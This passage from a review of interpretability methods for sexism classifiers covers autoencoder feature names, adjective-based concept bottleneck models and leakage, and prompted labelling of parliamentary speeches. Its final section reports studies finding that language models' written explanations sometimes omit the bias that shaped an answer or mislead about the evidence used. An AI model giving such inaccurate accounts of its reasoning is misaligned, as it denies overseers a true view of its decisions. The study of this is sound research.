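A feature's name is a hypothesis about when the feature is active, so it can be revised when someone finds a counterexample. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe systems in which language models test and revise their own descriptions in this way. For the invented feature, such a system might start with "sexism", find that "Women earn less than men" also activates the feature, and change the name to "generalisations about women".

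Renaming the feature is enough for anyone who only wants accurate names, but conclusions that relied on the old name still need to be revised. If a study reports that a classifier has a feature for sexism, and the feature turns out to be for generalisations about women, the study's claim has to change too. Some failures can't be fixed by better wording. When readers can't distinguish the texts that activate a feature from those that don't, no description of what they see in the texts will separate the two groups.

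Another reply is to check names against texts at all levels of activation, as in the table of the invented feature. This would catch the mistake with the top 20 texts, but the weaker levels can be hard to describe. Grindrod reproduces an automatic description of a feature whose strongest group of examples included "wanted", "kickstart", "my" and "period". A weaker group included "roughly" and "halfway", and the describing model labelled the activations at the weakest levels more random. Its summary for all the groups was first-person pronouns, actions and adverbs about the passage of time.

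Weak activations may also have no effect on the output. Suppose a classifier uses the invented feature only when it activates strongly, so its activations on the 800 medium and weak texts have no effect. Of the 200 strong texts, 150 are sexist and 198 mention women. The name "sexism" now fits 75% of the texts where the feature affects the output, rather than 30%. To learn what the feature does in the classifier, a researcher therefore has to find out which activations the classifier uses.

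In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) predicted features' effects from the model's weights, without reading any example texts. They multiplied each feature's direction by the vectors the model uses to score possible next words, which shows which words the feature promotes. One feature promoted "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models promoted a coherent group of words like this, by cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose after inspecting examples.

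They then switched off 100 such features in each of several layers and measured how much the score changed for the word each feature promoted most. For comparison, they switched off a feature of similar strength that had no coherent group of words. The named feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the named features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the comparison features.

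So ablation can strongly support a name that describes which words a feature promotes. But the test applies only to the minority of features with such a name, and Liu and Deng tested each one on the text that activated it most. "Sexism" is harder to test because the same result can fit rival names. Switching off the invented feature would lower a classifier's score for "Women are stupid" whether the feature stands for sexism or for mentions of women. A more informative test uses text that mentions women but isn't sexist, such as the sentence about the bus stop. If switching the feature off lowers that score too, the classifier is treating a mere mention of women as evidence of sexism.

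Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that an autoencoder never reproduces the activations exactly, so replacing them with its edited reconstruction also removes whatever it failed to reproduce. Subtracting only the feature's own contribution avoids this problem. They also caution that an edit can change the output through a route the model doesn't normally use, in which case the change doesn't show how the model arrived at its original answer.

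They also grade the evidence for feature descriptions. The evidence for a name is weak if it comes only from selected examples, and moderate if the name predicts which new texts will activate the feature and which won't. Stronger evidence requires counterexamples, inactive texts that closely resemble the active ones, and a check that the name distinguishes the feature from similar features. This check matters in a large autoencoder, where "mentions of women" might fit dozens of features equally well.

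By this standard, the evidence for the names that Li and colleagues used to choose toxicity features is mostly weak, because the model and the human annotators judged them from the same top snippets. The names in *GPT and Prejudice* have a better basis, because many of the prompts didn't contain the concept. But Mahran and Simbeck used the same prompts to assign the names and to measure how well they fit. Both studies could have used existing methods to test the names further. The survey's overall judgement of autoencoder features is mixed. They can be useful for discovering patterns and controlling models, and a feature may remain useful even if the explanation of its role is wrong.

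### Does a feature have a meaning of its own?

Naming features one by one suggests that each has a meaning by itself. Grindrod examines a philosophical version of this idea, in which word meanings in a language model are made up of features. The meaning of "king", for instance, might combine features for "masculine", "royal" and "leader".

An autoencoder reproduces a word's activations by adding up features, but this doesn't show that the features are units of the word's meaning. Grindrod explains why with an analogy. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be identical, and we could rebuild words by combining them, but a column of ink is not a part of a word's meaning.

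The features don't look like basic units either. A random sample from an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B includes features for roofing materials, sports injuries, and aviation regulations and pilot credentials. In Anthropic's autoencoder, the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick* noticeably activates four features. The strongest is a feature for the word "grow", and the other three add little to it.

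Larger autoencoders seem to learn features that are further from basic units. A small one might have five features, for circles, squares, red, blue and green, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger one can have a feature for each of the six combinations and represent the blue square with only one, which better satisfies the sparsity rule. Grindrod also discusses a feature for women's names that leaves out "Lily" because that name has its own feature.

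Grindrod defends a form of holism, the view that words get their meanings from their relations to other words. In a language model, these relations are similarities. For example, "king" is closer to "queen" and "prince" than to "breakfast". Features are also similar in this way to one another and to words, so Grindrod places them in the same network as words rather than treating them as its building blocks.

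Features are hard to treat as points in a network because they are directions in a continuous space. Between any two there is always another, so the network would have infinitely many points, which is hard to make sense of. Grindrod answers that only some directions should count, since nothing meaningful lies halfway between a feature for salt and one for air conditioning. That seems right for this pair, but it is less clear for hostile and benevolent sexism, where a remark such as "She's clever for a girl" could plausibly fall in between.

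The paper is about word meaning in language models, and Grindrod doesn't claim that human language has to work the same way. Feature names can also be tested even if holism is true, because there is a fact about which texts activate a feature, whatever gives it its meaning. The name "generalisations about women" can predict those texts better than "sexism" does.

If features depend on what else is in the autoencoder, whether it has one named "sexism" matters less than it seems. A small autoencoder might have a single feature for hostile remarks about women. A larger one, trained on the same classifier, might have separate features for such remarks about driving, cooking and football, and none for the rest. The classifier and the label it gives each text would be the same in both cases.

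## Sexism classifiers built from concepts stated in words

A concept bottleneck model scores a text on a fixed list of concepts, such as "insulting" or "paternalistic", and calculates its answer from those scores alone. Anyone can read the scores, change one that looks wrong, and see how the answer changes. People name these concepts before training, whereas they name an autoencoder's features afterwards, and those names may not fit.

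*FHSTP@EXIST 2025 Benchmark* (Labadie-Tamayo, Böck and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of this kind whose concepts are all adjectives. The team entered it in that year's EXIST competition on sexist tweets. The design comes from *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to hate speech and to replies that oppose hate speech.

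### Scoring a tweet on 132 adjectives

The competition's three tasks were to decide whether a tweet is sexist, whether its author is expressing, reporting or condemning sexism, and which of five kinds of sexism it contains. For each task, the team gave the language model o3-mini the definitions and some examples, and asked for 50 adjectives that would help tell the classes apart. Removing duplicates left 132 adjectives, though "documenting" is listed twice, so only 131 are distinct. They include "hostile", "paternalistic", "factual" and "sexist".

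The classifier processes a tweet in three steps:

1. It asks another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, whether each adjective describes the tweet. The adjective's score is the total probability that the answer begins with "Yes" or a variant of it.
2. A relevance gate multiplies each score by a number between 0 and 1, which depends on all the scores together.
3. A small network with one hidden layer turns the results into a probability for each class.

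If $v$ is the list of scores and $W$ is a table of weights, the last two steps are:

$$z=\sigma(Wv)\odot v\qquad \hat y=\mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{MLP}(z))$$

Training adjusts only these two steps and leaves Llama unchanged. Because the scores are probabilities rather than written answers, the same tweet always gets the same scores.

A smaller version with invented scores uses only three concepts, "insulting" ($v_1$), "paternalistic" ($v_2$) and "reporting" ($v_3$). Suppose the gate multiplies the first score by $\sigma(4v_1-6v_3)$ and the other two by 0.5. Suppose also that a single linear step replaces the small network, so the probability of "sexist" is $\sigma(5z_1+10z_2-2)$.

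| Sentence | Insulting | Paternalistic | Reporting | After the gate | Probability of "sexist" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | (0.88, 0, 0) | 0.92 |
| Stereotype | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | (0, 0.40, 0) | 0.88 |
| Report | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | (0.13, 0, 0.45) | 0.20 |
| Neutral mention | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0.12 |

The high score for "reporting" nearly closes the gate on "insulting", so this classifier can distinguish the boss's remark from an employee's account of it.

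### Results in the competition

The team also entered XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual transformer that they fine-tuned on the tweets, and a system that combined the adjective scores with a vector from the same transformer. The table gives each system's F1 score for English and Spanish together, with its rank in brackets. (The paper heads this column "Cross Ent.", apparently by mistake.) The ranks are based on a different measure, so they don't always match the order of the F1 scores.

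| System | Sexist or not | Author's intention | Kind of sexism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives only | 0.739 (105th) | 0.471 (72nd) | 0.546 (43rd) |
| Adjectives and transformer | 0.777 (21st) | 0.518 (16th) | 0.570 (19th) |
| Transformer only | 0.784 (18th) | 0.489 (55th) | 0.573 (28th) |

The first two columns are not a like-for-like comparison. For the yes-or-no task, the transformer had extra training data from earlier competitions, and the combined system's prompts described each annotator's age, gender and background. For the third task, the set-ups were more similar, and using the adjectives alone scored only about 0.03 lower.

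The adjective model was much worse than the transformer at predicting how the annotators had split. Its cross-entropy, the measure that training on soft labels is meant to reduce, was 2.07 on the yes-or-no task, compared with 0.84 for the transformer. Giving every tweet a probability of 0.5 would score no more than 1, so the adjective model must have been very confident about many tweets on which annotators were divided or took the opposite view.

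Across the five datasets in the hate speech paper, the adjective model had an average macro-F1 of 0.685, compared with 0.713 for a large fine-tuned transformer, though the adjective model scored higher on two of the datasets. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues point out that their classifier has only about 76,000 trainable parameters. That count excludes the roughly eight billion parameters in Llama, which does most of the computation.

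### Is it transparent?

Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues call both systems that use adjectives highly interpretable. This is doubtful for the combined system, because the transformer's vector reaches the final step without passing through the adjectives. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes such bypasses as a direct route for other information to influence predictions. A tweet's adjectives could all look sensible even if the vector determined the prediction.

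The adjectives-only model has no such bypass. To explain a prediction, the team lists the ten adjectives with the highest scores after the gate. These scores are the input to the small network, and the list doesn't show how the network uses them. For the report about the boss, the list would read "reporting, insulting", without showing that "reporting" counts against the label "sexist" and "insulting" counts towards it. The team's lists for whole classes have the same problem. "Inflammatory", "homogenizing" and "patriarchal" are in the top ten for tweets that are sexist, tweets that report sexism and tweets that condemn it.

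Changing one adjective's score at a time and recording how the output changes could fix this by making the last step of the adjective model readable. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes a text classifier with a similar bottleneck and uses such interventions to test whether the classifier's final step depends on a concept.

The scores are harder to explain. Suppose Llama had given the stereotype a score of 0.2 for "paternalistic" instead of 0.8, as it might if its training texts mostly treated such remarks as chivalrous. The probability of "sexist" would fall from 0.88 to 0.27, even though every weight in the readable part stayed the same. The dispute over whether it is paternalistic to say that men should protect women is nearly the same as the dispute over whether it is sexist. The classifier relies on Llama's judgment in that dispute, and nobody can read how Llama reached it. "Sexist"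 is also on the list of adjectives, so the explanation can even be that a tweet is sexist because Llama would call it sexist. The hate speech paper concedes that the research "does not solve the lack of transparency of LLMs".

Asking 132 narrow questions may still be better than asking one broad one, because people probably agree more about "insulting" than about "sexist" and can at least see which score to argue about. This helps when the scores are sensible, but some of the published ones aren't. For a Spanish tweet whose author hopes a woman won't vote because women shouldn't, the top ten adjectives include "assaultive" and "rape-advocating". For another, whose author begins by noting a large gender gap in their province, they include "patriarchal", "dismissive" and "prejudiced". These words may describe the gap, but they hardly describe a tweet that reports it. The hate speech paper reports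 the same confusion in a reply that scored highly for "sexist", although the word described the post it was answering.

The scores also depend on how the question is worded. When the researchers added a definition of the adjective to each question, the new scores correlated with the old ones at only 0.63 on one dataset and 0.59 on another. It is therefore unclear which sense of "paternalistic" a score of 0.8 refers to.

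In a user study, 15 colleagues of the hate speech team rated the top five adjectives for replies to hateful posts. They rated 42% of the adjectives relevant and 28% irrelevant. The share rated relevant ranged from 62% for replies that offered facts to 25% for replies that asked a question. These ratings measure how plausible the adjectives seemed, not whether the classifier relied on them in the sense that readers had in mind.

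### Scores that contain more than their names

The classifier correctly labelled the tweet about the gender gap as a report of sexism, even though the adjectives that scored highest for it suggest a sexist author. The final step may have learned that this combination of scores usually goes with reports. If so, it used information in the scores that the adjectives themselves don't express, which researchers call leakage.

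In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, for example, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score images of handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. They had removed all the 4s and 5s from the data, so the correct answer to both questions was always no, and the second network should have been right 50% of the time. It was right 69% of the time, because the scores were graded and how much a digit looks like a 4 is a clue to which digit it is. The first network had never been trained on odd and even, just as Llama was never trained on the competition's labels.

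Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define this kind of leakage with mutual information, $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *CBM-Bench* (2026) gives the formula for a concept's score $c$, its true value $c^*$ and the label $y$, where $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the label:

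$$\text{leakage}=\max\left(0,\;\frac{I(c,y)-I(c^*,y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

If none of 50 insults and 50 neutral mentions reports anything, the true value of "reporting" is no for every text and can't help predict the label. But Llama might score every insult 0.02 on "reporting" and every neutral mention 0.10, because a sentence about two women at a bus stop sounds slightly like news. A final step that splits the texts at a score of 0.05 would then classify all of them correctly, and the leakage would be 1, the maximum.

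Leakage also makes it risky to correct a score by hand. A moderator who sees 0.10 for "reporting" on the neutral mention might reasonably change it to 0, since the sentence reports no remark. The score is then below 0.05, so the classifier labels the sentence sexist.

Rounding the scores to yes or no helps. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding brought accuracy back to near chance on data where the concepts were uninformative. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a good deal about the data, so rounding may not be enough for a set as large as 132.

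The formula can't show whether the adjective model leaks, because it needs the true value of each concept, and no one has labelled the tweets for the 132 adjectives. Annotators would probably disagree about "paternalistic" much as they do about "sexist". *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't lower accuracy, and describes a test that uses only concepts irrelevant to the task. For sexism, one could train the final step on adjectives such as "maritime", "crunchy" and "alphabetical". If the model still classified tweets well, there would be less reason to trust the names of the real adjectives.

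The adjective papers don't report this test, but two results in the hate speech paper suggest that the names matter less than they appear to. The researchers replaced their experts' adjectives with 321 written by GPT-4o. The new list covered only 24% of the old one, even counting synonyms, yet macro-F1 fell by just 0.003 on one dataset and 0.019 on the other. They also shuffled one adjective's scores among the texts, which usually made almost no difference. The exception was "insulting" on a set of offensive German posts, where macro-F1 fell by 0.037. Leakage would explain these results, but so would redundancy, since "abusive", "hateful" and "hostile" mean similar things.

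### A definition in a prompt

Instead of using adjectives, researchers can also write their definition of sexism into a prompt and have a language model apply it. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* did this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 6,531 speeches between 1809 and 2004 that mentioned women in connection with voting. With each speech, Claude also received up to five speeches before it and five after. It first classified the speaker's stance on women's political rights as for, against, both or irrelevant. For relevant speeches, a separate prompt defined hostile and benevolent sexism, following Glick and Fiske, and asked Claude to flag each type and support each flag with a verbatim quote.

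To check the results, two researchers independently labelled 300 of the speeches, which took each of them about 40 hours. They then discussed their disagreements until they had one set of labels. The table shows Cohen's kappa, where 1 again means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| Agreement | Stance | Sexism of either kind | Hostile | Benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
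| Between the two annotators | 0.644 | 0.338 | 0.302 | 0.270 |
| Between Claude and the agreed labels | 0.711 | 0.488 | 0.543 | 0.463 |

The annotators were compared with each other before they discussed their labels. Claude was compared with the labels after discussion had removed some of the noise, so its higher figures don't mean that it was better than the annotators.

Sexism was much harder than stance for both people and Claude to label, and the researchers warn that the sexism results are more uncertain. Claude was usually right when it flagged a speech, but it missed more than half of the speeches that the annotators had agreed were hostile or benevolent. It found sexism in 54% of the speeches against women's political rights and 21% of those in favour. In the annotators' agreed labels, the shares were 77% and 38%. Both sets of labels show more sexism in the speeches against women's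 rights, so that difference looks reliable, although the exact percentages do not.

A model may not follow a written definition. The prompt's flag for benevolent sexism requires praise that justifies restricting women's roles. One of the study's examples is Ian Paisley, who in 1992 welcomed a female Speaker of the House and said that a woman has "a tenderness that some males do not have". He was generalising about women, but the quoted words don't restrict anyone's role, and he was welcoming a woman to one of the highest positions in Parliament. Claude seems to have applied a wider definition than the one in the prompt.

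In another case counted as Claude's mistake, Claude may have followed the prompt more closely than the annotators did. In 1913, a Mr Goldman argued that voter registration and the franchise were too large to combine in one bill. The annotators suspected a delaying tactic and agreed on the labels "against" and "hostile". Claude answered "irrelevant" because the speech was about procedure and, under the prompt, procedural objections do not count as substantive opposition.

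The results also depend on the model. With the same prompts, DeepSeek V3's kappa with the annotators was higher than Claude's on hostile sexism, at 0.639, and much lower on benevolent sexism, at 0.246. Switching models would therefore give a different picture of the history of benevolent sexism, even with the same definition.

### Judging one text by opposed values

If people disagree about what sexism is, a classifier could take the standard as an input. *Enabling Classifiers to Make Judgements Explicitly Aligned with Human Values* (Bang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) proposed this before prompting became routine. Its classifier takes a text and a sentence stating a value, and outputs "sexist", "non-sexist" or, if the value is irrelevant to the text, "not applicable".

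The researchers started with 19 categories of sexism from an existing dataset and wrote opposed values for each. For role stereotyping, one value is that men and women are equally capable of any role, and the other is that biological differences make certain roles suit women better. The sentence about men protecting women should count as sexist under the first value but not the second. They had a large language model write most of the texts used to train smaller classifiers.

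Building a classifier from concepts stated in words is attractive for contested categories because whoever uses it has to say which standard they want, rather than leaving that choice in the training labels, where a reader can't see it. The best classifier was right on 74% of the test items, compared with 34% for random guessing.

That comparison is too generous. In a third of the test items, the text is sexist under the stated value. In another third it is not sexist under that value, and in the rest the value is irrelevant. A classifier could ignore the text, answer "sexist" for every value that defines something as sexist and "non-sexist" for every value that defines something as not sexist, and be right 67% of the time. Its average F1 would be about 0.53, since it would never answer "not applicable". Classifiers trained only on a few human-labelled examples had an accuracy of 59% to 65%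 and an F1 of 0.52 to 0.55, so they may have learned little more than this rule. The best classifier's F1 was 0.74, which suggests that it used the text, at least to identify irrelevant values. When Bang and colleagues tested values from three categories that they had left out of training, the best accuracy fell to 58%.

The correct answers also came from a rule rather than from people who hold the values. Under the second value, the rule counts every text in the role-stereotyping category as non-sexist, even one that also calls women stupid. Someone who believes that certain roles suit women better might well call such a text sexist because of the insult.

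Some of the pairs aren't opposed values. The sentence meant to excuse stereotypes about women's behaviour says that women and men behave differently because of their upbringing and education, which many feminists would agree with. The one for the pay gap says that women earn less because they contribute less at work, which is a claim about facts. A better test would ask people with different views of sexism to write down their own standard and label the same texts. The classifier would then predict each person's labels from that person's statement.

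### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

A prompted model can also generate a written explanation of its answer, which is more convenient than reading 132 scores. But the explanation is also model output and may not reflect what led to the answer.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the concepts that a language model's explanation presents as influential with the ones that actually influenced its answer. It measures actual influence by having another language model rewrite the question with one concept changed at a time, then using a statistical model to estimate how much each change affects the answer. On questions about social bias, some explanations left out the influence of that bias. On medical questions, some were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer.

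The same method would work for sexism labels. Suppose a prompted classifier is given the sentence about men protecting women, along with the author's name. It labels the sentence sexist 80% of the time when the name is Dave and 40% of the time when it is Anna. If its explanations mention only the idea that women need protection, they may sound sensible, but they leave out the name, which had a large effect on the label.

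Evidence from hate speech labelling is mostly about how convincing the explanations are. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), annotators rated how well a system's explanations captured why a text was hateful. English and French explanations scored around 4 out of 5 or higher, and Greek ones scored lower. When the system misclassified a text, its explanation tended to add material to justify the decision, some of it irrelevant. Explanations also occasionally exaggerated how toxic a text was. A moderator who relied on them would get the most elaborate justifications in some of the cases where the system was wrong. The irrelevant details don't show that the explanations were unfaithful, because the system may have relied on them.

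The parliamentary study required Claude to quote the speech, which is stricter than asking for a free explanation because anyone can check that the words are there. But a quote doesn't show that those words led Claude to flag the speech. Claude may have flagged speeches more readily when the speaker opposed votes for women, and then found a patronising sentence to quote. That would exaggerate the difference between the two sides. The annotators' labels show a similar difference, but the annotators also knew each speaker's stance, because they labelled stance and sexism together. One could test for this bias by inserting a sentence that either side might have said, such as Paisley's remark about tenderness, into speeches for and against women's suffrage and counting how often Claude flags it in each.
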